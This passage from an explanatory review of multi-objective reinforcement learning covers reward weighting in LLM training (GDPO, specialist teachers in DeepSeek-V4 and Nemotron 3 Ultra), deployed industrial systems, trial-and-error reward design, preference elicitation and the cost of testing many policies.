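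Changing the weights did not reliably change the balance between correctness and length. With the weight on correctness fixed at 1, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely affected how many of the 7-billion-parameter model's replies exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect on AIME. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that writing a short reply is much easier than solving the problem, so the model maximises the length reward first.

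Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. When the two rewards are simply added, a short wrong answer and a long correct one each earn 1. With the condition, the short wrong answer earns 0. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of replies exceeded the length limit. GRPO with the same reward reached 53.3%, with 29.2% of replies over the limit. In this experiment, adding the condition had a larger effect than moderate changes to the rewards' weights.

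Others soon used GDPO in research projects. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that improves prompts for image generation, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a model that searches for information. But NVIDIA largely followed GRPO in the main reinforcement-learning stage of its own large model, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). GDPO keeps the rewards separate only until it adds up their advantages, and the trained model has a fixed balance between the rewards.

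### Specialists merged into one model

In 2026, DeepSeek and NVIDIA both trained specialist models and merged them. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes NVIDIA's earlier approach, which relied on training one model on many kinds of task in a single run. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that training still began this way, but that as tasks multiply, each contributes fewer examples to a training batch and the balance becomes harder to maintain. NVIDIA therefore also trained more than ten specialist "teachers", including some for software engineering, chat and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents.

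*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar approach that replaced its earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning. The final model, or student, writes replies and learns to match the teachers' probabilities for each next token. With $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\pi_{E_i}$ for teacher $i$, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the measure of difference that MO-MPO also used. The report explains that the weights $w_i$ typically reflect each teacher's importance, but the formula leaves their values open.

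The teachers mostly specialise in different tasks, such as mathematics or programming, so using several teachers does not usually keep conflicting objectives separate until late in training. When two objectives conflict within a single reply, such as accuracy and caution, the reward used to train the relevant teacher has usually settled the conflict already. For example, NVIDIA trained its teacher for factual questions to decline when unsure, and engineers adjusted the reward for declining throughout training to balance accuracy against invented answers.

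*Nemotron 3 Ultra*'s chat teacher is also trained on overall scores alone. Its reward model can first score two replies on each of several principles, but those separate scores are not used as rewards. Developers can change the principles without retraining the reward model, but they must retrain the chat model for it to reflect the change.

### What users can adjust

The closest thing to a user-adjustable trade-off in these reports is the choice of reasoning effort in *DeepSeek-V4*. Users can pick one of three modes, from a quick reply without written reasoning to the longest and most thorough reply. DeepSeek trained specialist models for the modes with different length penalties, then combined them into one model. Users are therefore choosing among three trade-offs between effort and quality that DeepSeek fixed in advance.

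This resembles a preference-conditioned policy with three settings for one trade-off. Users can't choose a point between the modes or set a weight on safety, correctness or helpfulness. They can ask any chatbot for a shorter or more cautious answer, but the model may follow that instruction poorly, and the instruction doesn't set the weight on a training reward. None of the reward designs described here lets users set such weights, though another developer's model may.

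## Why few deployed systems keep their objectives separate

Like developers of language models, developers of most other production systems fix the balance between objectives before release. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes four of the systems in the table: Facebook's notifications, the matching of drivers to passengers at the ride-hailing company DiDi, the BCOOLER controller for cooling commercial buildings, and Meta's bidding in advertising auctions. Meta's system has only one objective and is included for comparison.

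| Application | Stage reached | Objectives | How they were combined | Can anyone change the trade-off after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nile dams, 2025 | Simulation | 4 | Kept separate in a set of policies | Yes, by choosing another policy |
| Amazon totes, 2026 | Simulation | 1, with 4 limits | Penalties adjusted during training | No |
| Sawyer arm, 2020 | Hardware trial | 2 | Separate during learning, with fixed budgets | No |
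| Disney biped, 2025 | Hardware trial | 7 | Weights are an input | Yes, an engineer |
| Go2 walking, 2026 | Hardware trial | 3 | Weights are an input | Yes, an operator |
| Go2 carrying boxes, 2026 | Hardware trial | 2 groups | Weights are an input | A second network does |
| BCOOLER, 2022 | Live test | 1, with limits | Separate predictions, with limits applied at each decision | The limits, in principle |
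| ShareChat ranking weights, 2024 | Live test | 9 behaviours, 1 target | Weights learned to serve the target | No |
| LinkedIn notifications, 2025 | Live test | Several | A separate target for each | Yes, staff |
| Facebook notifications, 2019 | Production | 3 | Weighted sum | No |
| LinkedIn notifications, 2022 | Production | 3 | Weighted sum | Only by switching policies |
| ShareChat ads, 2024 | Production | 2 | Weighted sum | Only by switching policies |
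| DiDi dispatch, 2022 | Production | 3 | Weighted sum at each decision | Yes, in principle |
| Pinterest Homefeed, 2026 | Production | 2 | Weighted sum at each request | Yes, staff |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Public release | 2 | Threshold rule | No |
| GPT-5 safety training, 2025 | Production | 2 | Product | No |
| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | Public release | Effort and quality | Specialists merged into one model | Users choose among three modes |
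| Meta bidding, 2023 | Production | 1 | Nothing to combine | Does not apply |

Among the production and released systems with several objectives, only Pinterest's has a control designed for staff to set anywhere along a range. Published results for the other fully adjustable systems come only from simulation, hardware trials or live tests.

Several explanations fit this pattern. Most involve a difficulty that researchers have measured or proved, but it is conjecture that this difficulty deters companies.

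### One reward is often simpler

If a company's preferences are a known, fixed weighted sum of the objectives, combining the rewards into that sum doesn't change which policy is best. The company can then use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm and has only one policy to test.

Priorities do change, but retraining may be cheap enough to keep up. Facebook's notification policy runs on a platform called Horizon, which logs a vector of business metrics $\mathbf{M}_t$ with each decision. According to Rawat, Horizon combines these metrics only at training time:

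$$R_t = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{M}_t.$$

Suppose a notification leads to two interactions, and engineers give each interaction a weight of 1 and each message a weight of −0.5. The reward is 1.5. If they decide that people get too many messages, they can change the second weight to −1, which lowers the reward to 1, and retrain on the same logs. Horizon retrains its policies every day, so a new balance could take effect quickly. An adjustable policy would respond faster still, but that speed matters more for a robot in the middle of a movement than for a company that reviews its priorities every few months.

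DiDi combines its objectives even later. Every two seconds, it scores the possible matches between drivers and orders, roughly as

$$p\,\big(w_1 \cdot \text{fare} + w_2 \cdot \text{gain in future income} - w_3 \cdot \text{pickup distance}\big),$$

where $p$ is the chance that the trip goes ahead. Reinforcement learning supplies only the future income, which depends on where the trip leaves the driver. An ordinary matching algorithm then picks the set of matches with the highest total score. The engineers set the weights with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which weights to try next, and ran those trials in a simulator. In a two-week live test in five cities, driver income rose by about 1.3%.

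These systems show that merged objectives can work well commercially. But both companies compared their systems with older ones rather than with a multi-objective alternative, so they did not test whether separate objectives would have added anything.

### How teams choose the weights

Hayes and colleagues call the usual practice of guessing weights and then adjusting them "semi-blind", because a team may stop at acceptable behaviour when much better behaviour was available. On wind farms, for example, getting more power out of the turbines wears them out faster. Engineers often combine power and wear in a weighted sum and rely on operators' expertise to set the weights. Hayes and colleagues would prefer to show the operators a range of strategies.

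Trial and error seems to be the norm in reward design. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 expert practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% said by trial and error. They add that every publication surveyed for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also reported using trial and error.

Reward design is also easy to get wrong. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world, where it had to eat as often as possible in 200 steps. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and food and water are in different corners. The experts chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's rewards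 was not the one the expert wanted.

A common cause was that experts rated each situation separately, whereas the agent adds up rewards over time. Suppose food and water are six moves apart, and a designer gives 1 for being fed, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. The agent then does better if it stays by the water and never eats, even though the ranking looks sensible. A visit to the food allows only about ten meals before the agent gets thirsty, which gains about 10 × 0.2 = 2 points over waiting by the water, but the thirsty walk back loses 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 points.

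Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their rewards to the chosen algorithm or settings, so the rewards worked less well with others. In separate experiments with thousands of reward functions, a different algorithm, learning rate or discount factor largely changed which ones worked best. A team that switches to a new algorithm may therefore have to tune its weights again.

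Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, studied weight tuning more directly. They asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander so that they matched an expert's preferences. Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips, knew which clip in each pair the expert preferred, and could see the total reward that their current weights gave to each clip. Six of them also saw an alignment score. Without ties, this score is

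$$\frac{\text{pairs ranked as the expert ranks them} - \text{pairs ranked the other way}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

so agreeing with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs gives (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

Agents trained on participants' final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% of the time in the group without it. Participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The 20% average comes from five people and has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is what one perfect result and four complete failures would give. Participants also couldn't watch an agent trained on their weights, as an engineer normally would, because training takes too long for an interactive study.

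Weights do not always need precise tuning. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tested rewards for simulated arm movements. When the reward had no term for effort, changing the weight on distance by a factor of up to 1,000 made hardly any difference. In a tracking task, any bonus weight between 0.125 and 1 worked well. But too much weight on effort could make the arm fail at its task. The paper concludes that designers can choose from a fairly wide range of weights if they follow some basic principles.

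The evidence therefore supports Hayes and colleagues' criticism that tuning is haphazard, though this matters more in some tasks than in others. It is less clear that multi-objective training would help. Many of the mistakes in the grid world came from misunderstanding how rewards add up, and a multi-objective agent also needs a correctly written reward for each objective.

### Who supplies the preferences

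Keeping objectives separate lets whoever is responsible for a decision choose the balance, but that person then has to state a preference.

The most direct method is to show this person every reasonable option. But Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues note in *A Brief Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) that a full Pareto front is typically large, and choosing from it takes effort. With 100 policies on the front, someone who compares two at a time and keeps the winner needs 99 comparisons to find a favourite.

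If utility is a weighted sum, a few well-chosen questions can replace most of these comparisons, because preferring one outcome to another reveals something about the weights:

$$\mathbf{V} \text{ preferred to } \mathbf{V}' \implies \mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{V} - \mathbf{V}') > 0.$$

Suppose a dam operator weights power by $w$ and irrigation by $1-w$. If she prefers 10 units of power and 2 of irrigation to 5 of each, then $10w + 2(1-w) > 5$, so $w$ is above 3/8. If each question halves the remaining range, seven questions locate the weight to within 0.01. Six objectives have five independent weights, so the same precision takes roughly five times as many questions.

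This fails if her utility isn't a weighted sum. An operator who judges a policy by its worse result prefers (5, 5) to both (10, 2) and (2, 10). The first preference implies that $w$ is below 3/8 and the second that it is above 5/8. This contradiction is useful because it shows that a weighted sum is the wrong model, but someone still has to find a better one.

Sometimes the objectives are hard to define. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* considers measuring progress by the share of the route completed. By that measure, a car that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. According to the paper, the second car is far preferable. Keeping progress separate from safety and cost doesn't fix this, because the two cars have the same value vector. The solution is to judge each trip by a non-linear utility, as in ESR, or to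 define progress differently.

The same paper suggests expressing everything in money, which would make the weights unnecessary. Some conversions already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a manoeuvre that lowers the risk of a death by one in a million is worth $11.60. Other outcomes, such as a frightened passenger, are harder to price.

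Preferences are evidently hard to obtain, but that doesn't fully explain why companies merge objectives, because merging also requires someone to choose weights. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* points out that multi-objective training can leave the choice of utility function until afterwards, but that someone must often still make it before the system can run. That person can then at least compare real outcomes. Pinterest's staff, for instance, could look at estimated results before picking settings to test.

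Better ways of asking people what they prefer also help single-objective methods. Muslimani and colleagues developed a procedure that learns a reward directly from people's comparisons, and used it to train cars with distinct driving styles in the racing simulator *Gran Turismo 7*, with a separate merged reward for each style. A company that needs three styles could train three ordinary agents this way without asking anyone to set weights.

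### Policies that need rewards after training

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that a MORL agent with a non-linear utility may have to keep track of the rewards received so far even after it has stopped learning. An ordinary policy no longer needs rewards once training is over.

In their example, utility is the smaller of two returns, and the objective is to maximize average utility per episode (ESR). The agent first chooses between two routes. The safe route always gives a total of (3, 3). The risky route gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, after which the agent can add either (4, 0) or (0, 4).

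An agent that sees its rewards should take the risky route and then add whichever reward it is missing. It always ends with (4, 4), for a utility of 4.

If the rewards came from laboratory sensors that the finished product doesn't have, the designers could substitute a reward model, a network trained to predict the reward for each step. For the risky route, it predicts the average, (2, 2), whichever reward the agent actually received. The agent can't determine which objective still lacks a reward, so half the time it chooses wrong and ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8), which have a utility of zero.

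| Agent | Route | Final returns | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees its real rewards | Risky | (4, 4) | 4 |
| Same policy, with estimated rewards | Risky | (4, 4) half the time, otherwise (8, 0) or (0, 8) | 2 |
| Trained for estimated rewards | Safe | (3, 3) | 3 |

Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend that designers who expect to lose the real rewards use the reward model during training as well. The agent then learns that the risky route is worth only 2 and takes the safe one.

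This advice needs a qualification. Suppose that after the risky step the agent could also add (2, 2). The reward model would predict a total of (4, 4), with a utility of 4, but the real total would be (6, 2) or (2, 6), with a utility of only 2. An agent trained to maximise the estimated utility would choose the risky route over the safe one and be worse off. It is safer to let the agent see only the estimates during training but score each episode by its real rewards.

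Many systems avoid the problem. If utility is a weighted sum, then

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot (\text{past} + \text{future}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \text{past} + \mathbf{w} \cdot \text{future},$$

and the past adds the same amount to every remaining option, so it can't affect the choice. This covers robots whose operators adjust the weights of a linear sum.

A policy also doesn't need past rewards if they are always the same whenever it reaches a given state. Vamplew and Foale give the examples of environments with no randomness and environments that give no reward until the episode ends. Even without randomness, multi-objective Q-learning may need past rewards because it uses them to compare actions. Language models usually fit the second example because they receive a reward only for a complete reply. Llama 2's threshold and OpenAI's product are both non-linear ways of combining rewards, but neither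 model needs a reward while writing for a user.

In video games and online trading, the rewards remain available after training. The same is probably true of a social network, which records clicks and visits anyway.

The remaining cases combine a non-linear utility with randomness and rewards that are hard to measure outside the laboratory. Vamplew and Foale point to robots that learn to fold clothes or open doors using motion-capture sensors or thermal cameras. With a single reward, a manufacturer can do without this equipment after training. A multi-objective robot might still need it, and would then have trouble if the equipment failed.

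The example proves the problem exists, but it probably explains little of the pattern in the table. Most of the deployed systems use weighted sums, and Vamplew and Foale say nobody had reported the requirement before their paper. Some teams may have run into it without publishing, but that is speculation.

### Deployment is hard with one objective too

Reinforcement learning of any kind is rare outside simulators. Rawat reviewed field applications other than robotics and games and found few, most of them poorly documented. The successful ones made the same kind of decision many times a day, kept detailed logs, and gave the learned policy control over a small part of a system that already worked. Their gains over that system were typically one or two percent. Finance appears only in tests on historical data, and healthcare doesn't appear at all.

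*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows how much effort a small gain can take even with a single objective. Meta's system bids for advertisers to win as much value as it can within each campaign's budget. The researchers used reinforcement learning only to tune the couple of dozen adjustable numbers in the system's existing bidding rule.

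They first needed data on what happens when bids change. For two weeks, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 5% to the bids on a small share of traffic. This lowered performance on that traffic by about 0.5%, close to the largest drop Meta would accept. If the experiment covered a tenth of all traffic, the total loss would equal about four days of the gain that the tuned rule later produced.

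The logs covered about 200,000 campaigns and 1.2 billion bidding decisions. The researchers trained on them rather than on live auctions, where a half-trained policy could lose millions of dollars within hours. They used a version of conservative Q-learning, the method LinkedIn used for notifications. After training, they discarded the neural networks and kept only the tuned numbers, because advertisers want a bidding rule that someone can explain to them and Meta needs to be able to fix mistakes quickly.

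In two live tests, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion ad views, the tuned rule improved performance by 0.17% (95% interval 0.05% to 0.30%) and 0.16% (0.03% to 0.27%). In the simulator, the gain had been more than 0.5%.

Small gains therefore don't mean that using multiple objectives is failing. The multi-objective systems at LinkedIn and Pinterest had effects of a similar size or larger in live use, although the companies measured different things.

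These difficulties help explain why MORL is rarely deployed, but not why deployed systems merge their objectives. Facebook had already solved the logging, testing and retraining problems and stored its metrics as a vector, yet it still merged them for training. It may have done so because one reward is simpler or because several policies create extra work.

### Testing and explaining many policies

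Single networks like the Disney biped's have made it easier to train a range of policies, but they haven't made testing similarly easier, because each setting can behave differently with real users or on a real machine.

Testing ten new policies would have required Meta to accept less precise estimates or spend more time. Its first test compared two policies, and the interval extended about 0.125 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If Meta had divided the same traffic equally among the old rule and ten new policies, each group would have been 5.5 times smaller and the intervals $\sqrt{5.5} \approx 2.3$ times wider, or about 0.29 points on either side. A gain of 0.17% would no longer have been distinguishable from zero. Testing the policies one after another would have taken ten weeks, and Korenkevych and colleagues say they had to share test slots with many other teams.

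An adjustable policy has far more than ten settings, so companies test a few and assume the rest work. Pinterest tested three settings live, and at one of them the offline estimate had the wrong sign for one objective. That risk is tolerable for an image feed, but a team responsible for a heavy robot might prefer to test one policy thoroughly and deploy it without adjustable settings.

It is less clear whether separate objectives make a system harder to explain. Hayes and colleagues argue that they make it easier. In their example, a robot destroys a vase, and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. If the robot had one merged reward, it could answer only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate values, it could answer that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then see whether the robot misjudged the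 risk or gave it too much weight. The argument is persuasive, but it relies on a hypothetical example.

Meta's advertisers need an explanation of the rule itself, and a neural network that takes weights as an input is as opaque as any other. Rawat describes a budget hotel chain that reduced its pricing policy to a single discount so that its managers would accept it. For such managers, adjustable weights may make a system harder to accept.

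BCOOLER is a compromise between these needs. Its network predicts a building's energy use and 24 other sensor readings separately, and the controller rejects any action whose predicted readings come too close to their limits. For example, if cooling water must stay below 8 °C with a safety margin of 0.5 °C, the controller rejects an action predicted to bring the water to 7.6 °C, however much energy it would save. It usually picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, and if none remain, it returns control to the building's existing system. In live tests lasting about three months each, BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at another. Managers can check such limits one by one, which may be easier than judging a weight.

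The Meta calculation shows that the amount of extra testing can be large. This has plausibly led companies to choose merged rewards, but that is conjecture, since none of them gives it as the reason.

### What companies publish

This evidence comes from published accounts, which are a poor sample of what companies do. Companies have little reason to describe systems that give them an advantage, so private use is probably more common than it appears from the literature. They have even less reason to report failed live tests, so published gains are probably larger than typical ones. Rawat notes that almost every confirmed deployment comes from a few very large companies, including Google, Meta, Alibaba and DiDi, and that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on old data.

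Even published systems are easy to miss. LinkedIn reported in 2022 that it had put a notification policy trained with conservative Q-learning into production for all its users. Rawat writes that no confirmed production system uses this method as an unconstrained standalone controller. Rawat may not have come across the LinkedIn paper, or may not count a policy that only sends or holds notifications as unconstrained.

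Published accounts make it hard to judge what share of deployed systems keep their objectives separate. Adjustable systems may be even rarer in practice than in the table, because a new way to adjust trade-offs is easier to publish than another weighted sum. But a company might use an adjustable policy internally and describe it only as a recommender or a controller, so a search for multi-objective reinforcement learning would not find it. Published accounts also go out of date, because companies seldom publish a paper to say they have switched off an adjustable system.
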